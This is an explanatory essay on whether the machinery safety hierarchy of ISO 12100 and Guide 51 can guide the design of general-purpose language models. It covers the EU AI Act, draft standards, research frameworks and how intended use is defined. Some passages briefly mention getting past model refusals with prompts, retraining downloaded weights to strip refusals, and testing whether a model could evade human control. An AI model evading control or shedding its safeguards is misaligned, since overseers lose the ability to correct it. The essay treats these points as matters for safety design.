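# Applying the machinery safety design hierarchy to general-purpose language models

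## How machines are made safe in three steps, and what a language model is

The safety design hierarchy for machinery, known in the standards as the three-step method, sets the order in which a designer reduces risk. The designer first changes the machine itself so that it has fewer or weaker hazards, then puts guards and protective devices around the hazards that remain, and finally gives users instructions and warnings about the risk that is left. The method covers presses, saws, cranes and anything else with driven moving parts. A general-purpose language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, has no moving parts, and people use it for tasks its maker never listed. Whether the method can still guide the designer of such a product depends on the details of both.

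### Where the method comes from

Two documents set out the three-step method. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, comes from the two main international standards bodies. It is written for committees that write standards and applies to any product, process, service or system. ISO 12100 is written for machine designers. Its current edition dates from 2010, and Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012) is an identical national edition. The two documents share most of their vocabulary but define harm differently, which matters for software. Under ISO 12100, harm means only physical injury or damage to health, while Guide 51 also includes damage to property or the environment. A model that helps a thief empty a bank account arguably causes harm under Guide 51 but not under ISO 12100.

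The revision of ISO 12100 has gone slowly. The second draft, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), keeps the three steps but failed its ballot. CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* describes a dispute over the term "tolerable risk", the level of risk that society's current values accept in a given context. EU machinery law does not recognise the term and refers instead to residual risk, the risk that remains after risk reduction measures. A third draft, BSI's *BS EN ISO 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), came out on 20 July 2026. The 2010 edition remains the one to work from, and an August 2026 notice from the UK government (2026) still lists it as the designated standard.

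ISO 12100 gives the designer five actions to take in a fixed order. The designer first determines the limits of the machine, including what it is for, who uses it, where and for how long, and how it might foreseeably be misused. The designer then looks for hazards in every phase of the machine's life, from transport and installation to scrapping. The last three actions are to estimate the risk from each hazard, evaluate whether it needs reducing and, if it does, reduce it by the three steps. Guide 51 starts slightly earlier, with a list of the likely users and other people the product affects.

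The process is iterative. After each step, the designer estimates the risk again and checks whether the new measure has created another hazard, which is added to the list. ISO 12100 requires a separate pass for each hazard under each condition of use. Its flowchart also lets the designer return to the start and change the machine's limits. For example, a manufacturer might stop selling a machine for home use and supply only workshops. When aims conflict, the standard ranks them in this order: the machine's safety over its whole life cycle, its ability to do its job, its ease of use, and its cost.

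### From hazard to harm

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a turning blade or a live wire. It can hurt someone only in a hazardous situation, which is a circumstance that exposes a person to the hazard. A hazardous event, such as a slip of the hand, can then turn that exposure into harm. Under ISO 12100, designers assume that any hazard on a machine will sooner or later lead to harm if they take no measure against it, and they don't treat a clean accident record as a reason to presume that the risk is low.

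Risk combines the severity of the harm with its probability. Both standards break the probability down further, into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. In symbols:

R = f(S, P), where P = g(exposure, event, avoidance)

Neither document specifies f or g. ISO 12100 accepts that designers often lack the data for a numerical estimate and can give only a qualitative one, but it lists the factors to consider. Severity ranges from slight injury to death, and from one victim to several. Exposure grows with the number of people who need access to the danger zone, how often they go there and how long they stay. The hazardous event can have a technical or human cause. The chance of avoiding harm depends on how suddenly it comes and on whether the person knows of the danger and has the skill and reflexes to escape. Designers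 consider the most likely severity, but must also account for the highest foreseeable one, even if its probability is not high.

### A bench saw in three steps

A bench saw, or table saw, has a motor-driven blade that sticks up through a flat table. The operator lays a piece of wood on the table and pushes it along a fence into the blade. Setting the saw's limits includes deciding whether it is only for trained joiners or also for hobbyists, and what sizes of wood it takes.

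The most obvious hazard of a saw bench is contact with the moving blade. The wood can also close on the blade behind the cut, causing the blade to throw it back at the operator. After switch-off, a blade can take up to two minutes to stop, according to the *Woodworking safety information sheet* (2018) from HSENI, the Northern Irish regulator, which therefore requires brakes on saw benches.

There is unusually good data on the first of these hazards. In a 2023 Federal Register notice, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that hospital emergency departments treated 26,500 blade-contact injuries in 2017. Nearly all involved fingers, and about one in ten was an amputation. Severity is high, exposure lasts as long as someone feeds wood by hand, and a hand that slips has almost no time to get away, so the designer has to reduce the risk.

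**Step one, inherently safe design.** A saw has to cut, so the designer cannot remove the blade, but can change how near people come to it. ISO 12100 lists mechanical and automatic feeding among the inherently safe design measures because it keeps hands away from the cutting point, and WorkSafe New Zealand's *Circular saw benches* recommends power feeds wherever possible. The designer then repeats the loop, because a feeding device can trap or crush a hand and can create danger while someone clears a fault. On a press, by contrast, the designer can remove a crushing hazard by narrowing the gap between moving parts until no part of the body fits in, and that hazard then needs no guard.

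The second step is to add safeguards. The hood over a saw blade is a guard, meaning a physical barrier. Behind the blade is a riving knife, a curved metal plate that keeps the two halves of the cut apart. *Circular saw bench (Rip saw)*, from the British regulator HSE, requires it to sit within 8 mm of the blade. Some saws also have a protective device that senses the electrical properties of a finger touching the blade, then stops the blade or pulls it down within moments. When staff of the US Commission pushed a probe into one such saw at one metre per second, the blade cut between 1.5 and 2.8 mm deep. The Commission's proposed limit was 3.5 mm, based on the depth at which a cut finger begins to need more than simple treatment.

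The third step is **information for use**. *Rip Saw* (2020), an instruction card from the British trade federation BWF, gives examples of what is left to written instructions. Only trained and authorised people may use the machine. They must use a push stick for the last 300 mm of the cut and report faulty guards to a supervisor. These measures work only if people read the card, remember it and comply.

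### Why the order runs this way

Both standards give the same reason in almost the same words. Measures inherent in the product are likely to stay effective, but even well-designed guards can fail, people can defeat them, and users may not follow instructions.

Table saw injuries provide a rough check of the part about guards. Consumer Reports' *Consumer Comments on CPSC Table Saw Special Study* (2019) cites the Commission's 2017 study, in which the blade guard was not in use in 89 percent of the injuries. That figure is limited evidence on its own, because some cuts require the operator to remove the guard, and it doesn't show how often people saw without a guard and come to no harm. The trend over time is stronger evidence. From January 2010 the voluntary US standard required an improved, modular guard on new saws, yet injuries stayed at roughly 30,000 a year through 2021, with no statistically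 significant change. Commission staff concluded in the Federal Register notice that a guard is effective only if people use it, and that people removed the new guards for much the same reasons as the old ones.

However, ENR's *Trump Administration Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Safety Rule* reports that the same 2017 study suggested modular guards cut the risk of injury by about 85 percent, which is hard to reconcile with the flat totals. The Commission had proposed to require blade-stopping performance, and expected the price of the cheapest saws to more than double. It announced on 20 August 2025 that it was dropping the plan, according to *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* from the Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group. None of these figures compares hand-fed saws with power-fed ones, so they support ranking design above guards only indirectly. They do show how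 much of a guard's value depends on the person it protects.

Because the steps are ranked, information for use "shall not be a substitute" for the correct application of the first two, in the wording shared by Guide 51 and ISO 12100. A manufacturer who can fit a guard may not print a warning instead. Under ISO 12100, the operator's training and experience also do not excuse the designer from a practicable design change or safeguard. Adler and Klaes (2022), in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate the steps with a less powerful engine, a light barrier that triggers a shutdown, and a warning sign, in that order of preference.

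Designers may move on to guards when a design change cannot reasonably remove the hazard or reduce the risk enough. They may likewise move from guards to warnings and instructions when guards cannot reasonably reduce the risk enough. Anyone who checks a designer's work therefore needs to know why the designer moved on from each step.

### How a language model is made and delivered

A language model is a program that continues text. The software splits the text into short pieces called tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, producing an answer one token at a time. The calculation uses a set of numbers called weights, and anyone who has a copy of them has, for practical purposes, the model. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more.

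Nobody writes the weights by hand. They start out random, and the model maker finds useful values by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the maker runs an enormous body of text through the model, including web pages, books and computer code, and at each point the model predicts the next token. An algorithm then shifts the weights slightly so that the token which really came next becomes more probable. In mathematical terms, training lowers the sum of

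−log p(next token | the tokens before it)

over the training text. No engineer specifies French, bookkeeping or chemistry. The model acquires whatever helps it to predict the text, and that includes knowledge which can do damage in the wrong hands. As a rule no separate component holds any one subject, so there is nothing to unbolt as one would unbolt a part from a machine. The maker can, however, choose what goes into the training text.

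A model that has only been pretrained continues text well but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Its maker then trains it on examples of good answers. Next, the model produces its own answers, and people, other models or automatic checks score them. The training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Models learn at this stage to refuse certain requests. Refusing is a learned tendency that comes from the same weights as every other answer, not from a separate mechanism.

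Most people use a model only through a product that a system builder has put around it. The product includes standing instructions, which the software places ahead of the user's text, as well as user accounts, logs and often a content classifier, a separate program that labels requests or answers as allowed or blocked. It may also include a search function. In an agent, the software also treats parts of the model's output as commands. It carries them out in a browser, a mailbox or a command line and feeds the results back as text, from which the model produces the next command. The same model can therefore be used to draft an e-mail in one product and to send it in another.

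The model maker can offer the model and the product around it over a network, or release the weights for download. If the model is offered over a network, the weights stay on servers that the maker or a partner controls, and users only exchange text with the model. If the weights are released, anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the original product around it, and can train it further. The company that puts the finished product to use, called the deployer, may be a third party, such as a bank that buys a customer-service assistant. One company can also make the model, build the product and deploy it.

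These arrangements decide which parts a designer can change, and for how long.

| Part | Who can change it | If the weights stay on a server | Once others have downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Model maker, before training | A change needs new training, and the new model can replace the old | Existing copies stay as they are |
| Trained behaviour | Model maker | The maker can retrain and update the model | Any holder can retrain a copy, including its refusals |
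| Standing instructions and classifiers | System builder, and the model maker on its own servers | Open to change at any time | Whoever runs a copy can leave them out |
| An agent's tools and permissions | System builder and deployer | Open to change at any time | Whoever runs a copy decides |

The text a language model receives in use is the one input that no designer controls. It comes from the user and, when an agent reads web pages or e-mail, also from strangers.

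## How law, standards and researchers have applied the order to AI

The three steps appear in European AI law in a looser form than in the machinery standards. The EU's 2024 AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include systems for listed purposes such as hiring, education, credit and policing, and some safety components in regulated products. The provider, the company that puts such a system on the market under its own name, must manage the system's risks throughout its life. Article 9(5) sets out how the provider must reduce those risks.

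### Article 9(5) beside the three steps

The legal scholar Jonas Schuett was among the first to connect this provision with the safety standards. In *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), he argued that the provision's three types of measure resemble the three-step method in Guide 51, and illustrated them with a language model that produces toxic text. The table shows his example beside the current wording from the European Commission's *Article 9*.

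| Three-step method | Article 9(5) of the AI Act | Schuett's example |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Eliminate or reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development | Train the model further so that it produces less toxic text |
| Safeguards | "Where appropriate", add mitigation and control measures for risks that cannot be eliminated | Add safety filters or other content detection |
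| Information for use | Give deployers the required information and, where appropriate, training | Inform and train users |

Schuett also found the surrounding process "very similar" to Guide 51. The provider repeats the same loop of risk assessment and reduction until the remaining risk is acceptable, and must stop development if it never is. The matching sequence of steps is better evidence than the shared vocabulary, which proves little. The Act does not cite Guide 51, and Schuett borrowed many of his definitions from the guide because the proposed law had none of its own.

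The AI Act also has a more direct source in the EU's medical devices regulation. *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) showed that the Commission's 2021 proposal closely followed that regulation's wording. The regulation requires manufacturers to take the same three steps "in the following order of priority". The AI Act kept the steps but omitted those words, and requires only that the provider ensure all three.

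VDE, a German electrical engineering association that also sells advice on the Act, says in *Risk Management for High‑risk AI Systems* (2026) that the Act does not rank the measures. The Act contains no explicit ranking, but the conditions attached to each measure preserve some of the order. Control measures are for risks that the provider cannot eliminate, which presupposes an attempt to eliminate them. A provider who could feasibly remove a risk by design, but prints a warning instead, has not met the design requirement. Unlike ISO 12100, the Act does not state outright that information may not substitute for design or guards, so an assessor has to infer this from the rest of the paragraph in the Act.

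### From "as far as possible" to "technically feasible"

The Commission's AI proposal required providers to reduce risks by design "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino thought this unworkable, citing evidence from medical devices. The medical devices regulation defines the phrase so that manufacturers need not reduce a risk further if doing so would worsen the balance between a device's benefits and its risks, but the AI proposal omitted this definition. In 2010, the Commission had also objected to a risk management standard for medical devices because it let manufacturers take cost into account, and ISO then clarified that in Europe they could not. An industry group for the bodies that certify devices reported that manufacturers no longer knew where to stop reducing risks. Some consultants told their clients to keep the cost calculations in a separate document.

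The European Parliament proposed "as far as technically feasible" instead, and the final law uses similar wording. This softened the original proposal, since providers do not have to attempt what current technology cannot do. Parliament also wanted the remaining risk to be "reasonably judged" acceptable, but the final text omits "reasonably". Read literally, the feasibility test is still stricter than the one in ISO 12100, which lets a designer move on to guards when a design change cannot reasonably do the job. For example, training a new language model on cleaner text is nearly always technically feasible, though it may cost more than the product will ever earn.

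Another paragraph of the article limits the provider's duties to risks that design, development or adequate technical information can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate. Legal scholars disagree about whether the final text as a whole allows a full weighing of costs against benefits.

Article 9 binds only the providers of high-risk systems. A general-purpose model is not covered just because it is powerful, but a CV-screening tool built on it is, and duties along the supply chain govern what the tool's builder can expect from the model maker. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 9, because the supporting standards were late. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but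 providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

### The draft standard that restores the ranking

One of the late standards, prEN 18228, is meant to turn Article 9 into a working procedure. Its enquiry draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), has a clause called "Hierarchy of risk control", with a subclause on how to apply it. In February 2026, three months before the date on that draft, VDE described the hierarchy as inherently safe design, then protective measures, then user information and training. So the standard makes explicit the order that readers have to infer from the Act.

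The draft covers more kinds of harm than the machinery standards do. Its process addresses risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, as well as risks to health and safety. The draft requires each provider to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify an acceptable level. Its definition of a risk management file comes from the medical device standard, which fits Fraser and Bello y Villarino's account of the Act's own origins.

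The draft carries a warning that it is not a European Standard and may change without notice, and the German standards body DIN (2026) scheduled a public enquiry on it for 11 September to 11 November 2026. If the standards bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers. Providers can still comply another way, but they would then have to show that their method is good enough.

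### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The makers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act, and a voluntary code describes how to meet them. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), covers models with "systemic risk", roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. Its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

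The code lists its mitigations and does not rank them. Its central requirement, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) sets beside the published safety frameworks of five AI companies, is for safety mitigations that are "appropriate along the entire model lifecycle". The code then gives examples:

- filtering the training data
- monitoring and filtering what goes into the model and what comes out
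- training the model to refuse certain requests
- giving access in stages, for instance to vetted users first
- offering safety tools to other companies that use the model
- techniques that give quantitative guarantees about the model's behaviour
- techniques for making groups of AI agents safe, such as identifiers for agents
- other emerging methods, such as making a model's reasoning more transparent

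In ISO 12100's terms, this list goes from a design measure to a safeguard and then back to something closer to design. It omits warnings to users, and a separate chapter on transparency covers documentation for companies that build on the model.

The code requires mitigations to be robust enough under adversarial pressure, for example when someone uses prompts to get past the model's refusals or further training to remove them. Mitigations must also suit the way the maker releases the model, but the code doesn't rank them. Its robustness requirement is close to the reason the machinery order puts design first, which is that built-in measures are the most likely to stay effective. The code requires effectiveness directly and lets the maker choose the means, which is sensible where nobody yet knows which measures last. The drawback is that the code doesn't require a signatory to tell an assessor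 why it chose a filter over a change to the model.

The 2026 amendment takes the same approach to one harm. It bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also covers systems made for other purposes if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider has no adequate safeguards. A recital lists possible safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection, in no order of preference. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely.

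### AI inside machines

Regulation 2023/1230, which replaces the EU's Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, keeps the strict order by requiring manufacturers to take the three steps "in the order given". EUbusiness reports that the regulation is also the first EU machinery law to deal with the safe use of AI, and that it makes outside certification compulsory for six categories of machinery. Two of the six concern machine learning that performs a safety function.

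For a machine whose behaviour evolves as it learns, the regulation requires the manufacturer's risk assessment to cover the changes that the manufacturer can foresee when it sells the machine. The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time. A warehouse robot can learn better routes under these rules because its task and movement space are already defined, but a general-purpose language model has no defined task.

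The AI Act was originally going to apply to such machines too. The 2026 amendment took machinery out of the Act's high-risk regime and instructed the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect Article 9 of the AI Act, among other articles, so the Act's unranked list and the machinery rule's "in the order given" will be in the same annex. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers may rely on those written for the AI Act. No such machinery standards exist yet, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, but the essential safety requirements apply regardless.

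ISO's technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 offers non-binding guidance on including machine learning in an ISO 12100 risk assessment. It reportedly finds the existing method suitable where the AI performs individual tasks. *EN ISO 12100 is being revised*, by IBF Solutions, a company that sells risk assessment software, describes the report's subject as AI in machines that are "intended to operate within certain limits". Those limits explain why the finding is so reassuring. If the AI only decides how hard a gripper squeezes, the designer can list the ways it might go wrong and put a mechanical limit on the force. The finding does not support using the method on a model without such limits.

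The revision of ISO 12100 adds little on AI. Two drafts have failed their votes. IBF Solutions reports that the third, which Austrian Standards opened for comment on 1 August 2026, would extend the standard's scope to the effects of AI on machine safety. It would list restrictions on the use of AI among a machine's limits, and "unintended self-developing behaviour" among the operating states that a designer considers. It refers readers to ISO/TR 22100-5 for details. IBF Solutions calls the draft essentially an editorial revision and expects it to disappoint anyone hoping for specific guidance on AI or cybersecurity.

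The objections that led to the third draft had nothing to do with AI. The French labour ministry raised two of them. One concerned guards for moving transmission parts, such as belts and gears, and the new draft tightens that rule. The ministry also objected that a flowchart would let a designer stop at "tolerable" risk without completing the reduction process the law requires. The third draft leaves the flowchart unchanged, so the dispute may return at the next vote.

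### Versions from safety research

Researchers have changed the steps more freely than legislators have. In *Principles of engineering safety* (2008), the philosophers Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson sorted 24 safety principles from the engineering literature into four groups. The first group, inherently safe design, means the same as in ISO 12100. Safety reserves are margins, such as a cable that can bear several times its expected load. Safe fail means that the system enters a harmless state when something fails, as when a train stops because the driver lets go of the dead man's handle. Procedural safeguards cover training, instructions and inspections.

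The groups are a classification, not a required sequence. Möller and Hansson used them to argue that much of safety engineering makes sense only as protection against uncertainty. In their usage, an engineer faces a risk when the probabilities are known and an uncertainty when they aren't. For example, a cable with a large reserve of strength protects people even if the engineer's estimate of the load was wrong, or if the cable fails in a way that nobody thought of.

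Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, carried the four groups over to machine learning in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (2016). He defined safety as reducing both the risk and the uncertainty of harmful outcomes, and argued that ordinary training deals only with the risk. Training looks for a model h with a low expected loss,

R(h) = E[L(X, h(X), Y)],

where X is the input, Y the correct answer and L the penalty for a wrong one. The average is worth little if the cases met in use differ from those in the training data.

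Varshney's equivalent of a safety reserve deals with that gap. Let θ stand for whatever the designer does not know about the conditions of use, and let R\*(θ) be the lowest loss that any model could reach if θ were known. The designer then picks the h that makes

max over θ of R(h, θ) / R\*(θ)

as small as possible. The chosen model is never worse than the best possible one by more than that factor, whichever conditions turn out to hold. It may do slightly worse on average, much as a thicker cable costs more.

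For inherently safe design, Varshney proposed using models that people can interpret and excluding inputs with no causal link to the outcome. For safe fail, he proposed the "reject option", in which the model declines to answer when its confidence is low and passes the case to a person. His procedural safeguards included improving user interfaces and publishing code and data.

The scheme suits a program that scores loan applications. Such a program has perhaps a few dozen inputs, which an analyst can review and remove one by one, and a wrong answer has a definite meaning. A general-purpose language model takes whatever people type as input, and no single loss function measures harm across legal advice, computer code and chemistry. The reject option has the clearest counterpart in current products, the refusal. But Varshney's model declines when its confidence in an answer is low, while a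 language model may refuse to explain how to make a nerve agent even when it could answer correctly.

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025), a paper from the University of York, distinguishes two approaches to safety. Traditional safety engineers take the downstream approach, judging a system where people use it, for instance a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Work on large language models is mostly upstream. Researchers examine the model apart from any application to find out whether it could evade human control or help someone build a bomb. ISO 12100 is entirely downstream, since its procedure begins with the machine's limits.

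The York group also ranks controls for general-purpose AI on five levels, using a drone and the treatment of sepsis as examples. Unlike ISO's order, the group's places controls outside the model above changes to the model itself, which at first seems to reverse the machinery hierarchy.

The argument for the reversal is that engineers can't verify the effects of training as they can verify a change to a machine's design. Narrowing the gap on a press works because anyone can measure the gap and see that no finger fits. Training changes billions of weights at once, and nobody can inspect them and confirm that a dangerous behaviour has gone. Tests help, but they cover only the cases that someone thought to try, which isn't enough where the harm would be grave. A conventional component outside the model can be simple enough to check completely. For example, the maker of an assistant that drafts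 e-mail but must never send it could train the model not to send messages, or could leave the send command out of the surrounding software. An engineer could confirm in an afternoon that the software has no such command.

How far this contradicts ISO 12100 depends on what counts as the machine. If the product is the model alone, removing the send command is an external restriction, and York's preference overturns the standard order. If the product is the whole assistant, the same change is inherently safe design in the strictest sense, because the finished product cannot send mail at all. Content classifiers are a harder case for York because they sit outside the model but are usually learned models themselves, with the same opacity. The group also warns that several protections can fail together for a shared reason.

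## Setting limits for a product with no specific application

The York group's e-mail assistant was easy to restrict because it had one job. ISO 12100 assumes that every product has such a job. The Standards Malaysia edition defines a machine as an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves, "joined together for a specific application".

A general-purpose language model has no moving parts and no specific application. The lack of moving parts is the smaller problem. ISO's second draft of the revision notes that the risk assessment process can work equally well for risks other than injury, such as damage to property. But every later step depends on knowing the application. To find hazards, the designer lists the operations the machine will perform, the tasks people will carry out around it, the materials it will process and the surroundings it will run in.

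ISO 12100 works well for a versatile machine such as a lathe. A lathe can turn chair legs, chess pieces or gun parts, but its hazards come from the spinning workpiece and the cutting tool, so they stay much the same whatever it makes. Most of a language model's hazards depend on what the text is about and what somebody does with it. A wrong word is harmless in a limerick but can kill someone if it appears in the dosing schedule for a strong medicine. Defining the model's application as continuing text is therefore of little use for identifying hazards, although the description is accurate.

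### Use, space and time limits

ISO 12100 sorts limits into use, space, time and a few others. Use limits cover the intended use and foreseeable misuse, the machine's operating modes, the age, abilities and training of its users, and other people who might be exposed. Operating modes carry over easily to language models, since the same model may answer in a chat window, complete code in an editor or run as an agent. The designer should treat these modes separately, because an error that produces an odd sentence in chat can delete a file when the model runs as an agent.

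Users are harder to define. A manufacturer without specific information about them should work from general information about the intended population, such as body measurements. For a chatbot, that population is nearly everyone. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* puts the number of ChatGPT users at more than 1 billion, and OpenAI's published age figures cover only people who stated their age. ISO 12100 also sorts bystanders by how much they know about the hazards, from operators of neighbouring machines down to visitors and children. With a language model, the least aware are people who don't know a model was involved, such as a tenant whose landlord had a chatbot write the eviction letter.

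Space limits include a machine's range of movement, the room people need around it, and its interfaces with the operator and power supply. A model that only returns text has no useful equivalent to a range of movement, because its effects occur wherever a reader acts on the text. An agent does have a range, which its designer can define by listing the folders it can read, the accounts it can write to and whether it can reach the open internet. Another engineer can then check that list against the software's permissions. Whether a person sees the output before anything happens also matters, as the counterpart to the operator interface.

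To set time limits, the designer of a machine considers how long it and its wearing parts will last and how often they need service. A language model's weights do not wear out, but its knowledge goes out of date because its training text ends on some date. The treatment it describes for an infection may be right at release and superseded two years later. A sensible life limit is the date after which the maker no longer vouches for the model's knowledge in a given field. The service interval becomes a rule for repeating the tests whenever the model maker updates the model or the system builder changes its instructions or tools. A maker that hosts the model can switch it off when it reaches its life limit, but nobody can recall a downloaded copy.

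The remaining limits include the properties of the material to be processed. For a language model, these are the languages, file types and input lengths that the maker has tested. The second draft of ISO 12100 would add limits on the use of AI, as well as restrictions on user access and data flow, which suit software well.

A designer can fill in most of the form for a language model, except for the intended use. The designer can instead infer the use from what people do with the product, declare a narrower range of uses, or restrict who gets access.

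### Inferring the purpose from use

Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, intended use means use in line with the supplier's information or, where there is none, with "generally understood patterns of usage". Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) measured those patterns for ChatGPT in *How People Use ChatGPT*, running an automated classifier over a representative sample of conversations from the consumer product. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together accounted for nearly 80 percent of the conversations, while programming and self-expression each had a small share. Messages unrelated to work had grown from 53 percent to more than 70 percent by July 2025.

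These patterns change over time. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from OpenAI's data that practical advice is now the most common use, at 28.1 percent of requests. A limits statement based on the 2024 figures would now list the wrong use first.

Broad topics also make it hard to see the uses that matter most for safety. In United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, "practical guidance" covers workout plans, hobbies and school tutoring. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* gives a finer breakdown, based on 3.4 million conversations that American volunteers shared between July 2025 and June 2026. Health and medicine was the largest of its 28 subjects, at one conversation in ten. Its share peaked at about one in eight around 5 and 6 am, when few doctors are available.

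*40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (Medical Economics, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that more than 5 percent of messages worldwide concern health care. By either measure, health is an ordinary use of the product, and some of that use is fairly risky. Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, found for the Pew Research Center that people's reasons for using chatbots for health include diagnosing themselves and learning more about lab results.

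How common companionship use appears depends on whether it is measured as a share of messages, a number of messages or a share of people. In the data of Chatterji and colleagues, as summarised by United Nations University, relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9 percent of messages and role-play 0.4 percent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, these together come to about 57 million. Gallup's study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33 percent had used AI as a companion and 68 percent had asked it for advice, according to Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults in which 33 percent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year,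 mostly through general-purpose assistants and only rarely through apps built for companionship.

Guide 51 does not specify whether a pattern of use is a share of messages or a share of people. The share of people is more useful for a risk assessment, because exposure grows with the number of people exposed. The content of the conversations also matters. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that where people treated ChatGPT as a companion, 24.3 percent of conversations concerned mental health. The Gallup study found more loneliness among people who used AI as a friend, but its results did not show which caused the other. The designer can write the limits without knowing the cause, since lonely people are among the users either way.

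Usage data have two defects as a boundary. Guide 51 allows falling back on them only where the supplier has given no information, and nearly every model maker publishes a usage policy. More seriously, frequency tables leave out rare uses, including the few that could do the most damage. The data work better as a minimum, so any use that appears in them belongs inside the limits, whether or not the maker wanted it.

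### Declaring a narrower range of uses

The designer can instead limit the product to stated uses. ISO 12100 allows this, and a manufacturer that withdraws a machine from home use can support the new limit by no longer supplying the shops where householders buy. A limit stated only in the terms of use has no such measure to support it. If a tenth of a chatbot's conversations concern health, writing "not for medical advice" in the terms does not change the product. Under Guide 51, the design process should account for predictable behaviour even when the supplier thinks people are using the product wrongly.

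An assessor can test a declared range by trying to use the product outside it. Suppose a system builder sells a tool that checks prescriptions for dangerous combinations of medicines. If the tool accepts only a prescription record and returns only a list of interactions, nobody can use it to get help with a tax return. If the builder has added a free text box, the model behind it will probably do the tax return, which would make the product's actual range wider than the declared one.

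Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos raised a legal version of this problem in *ChatGPT and the AI Act* (2023), while the law was still a draft. The Act sorts AI systems largely by "intended purpose", the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Helberger and Diakopoulos objected that companies do not build generative AI for a particular context or conditions of use. Users decide the purpose later and on an enormous scale, so a classification made before release can miss the risk. They proposed treating general-purpose AI as a separate category and monitoring it for wider risks to society.

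The final Act partly does this by placing duties on the makers of general-purpose models, whatever the models' purpose. Its high-risk rules still depend on intended purpose, and the objection holds there for an open assistant. The Act's recitals allow for a general-purpose system to be high-risk in its own right, but under the definition of intended purpose, this depends largely on how the provider describes the product. The objection has little force for the prescription checker, because its builder does choose the context.

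### Restricting who may use it

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, only to selected organisations for defensive security work. OpenAI ran a comparable scheme that year for vetted security professionals. This approach fits ISO 12100, whose use limits include the training and experience that the designer expects of users.

In a restricted release, the maker gives access only to customers it has approved, and can set conditions and withdraw access from anyone who breaks them. But those customers can still use the model for many purposes. Staff at a security firm can ask it about anything, and a model that can find flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. The restriction also works only while the maker keeps control of the weights and customers keep their passwords secure. A maker that vets or trains its users must still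 carry out the first two steps of the hierarchy, inherently safe design and safeguarding.

Vetting makes sense for a skill that few people need, but makes little sense for a homework helper. It also works well with a declared purpose. The builder of the prescription checker could admit only pharmacy staff, and could tell from a few weeks of logs whether they use it as declared.

### Unfinished machines

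Machinery law has long covered products whose purpose is decided later. EU law defines partly completed machinery as an assembly that cannot perform a specific application by itself and is meant only to be built into other machinery. Its manufacturer supplies assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, which lists the safety requirements the assembly already meets. Whoever builds the final machine then assesses the safety of the whole machine.

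An industrial robot arm, for example, can move but has no task until someone adds a gripper and a program. The international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, therefore has two parts. Part 1 covers the robot. Part 2 covers the robot application, which includes the gripper or other tool, the defined intended use, the program and the workpieces. It also covers the robot cell, which is the application plus whatever protects people from it. Nelson Shea (2025), who headed the working group that revised both parts, explains them in *Warning! Explicit Content*.

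Association for Advancing Automation's *Updated ISO 10218* (2025) assigns part 1 to manufacturers and part 2 to system integrators, the firms that set robots up for a task. Nelson Shea specifies that part 2 applies to whoever does the integration, so a factory that buys a robot arm and sets it up must also meet part 2. The second draft of ISO 12100 similarly includes a note that the "designer" can include an integrator, a supplier or a user who makes safety-relevant modifications.

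The robot manufacturer still does a substantial share of the work. The 2025 edition of part 1 requires more than 20 safety functions, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. Manufacturers must also explain how integrators can extend some of these functions to added equipment, for instance so that the robot's speed limit still works when its base is moving.

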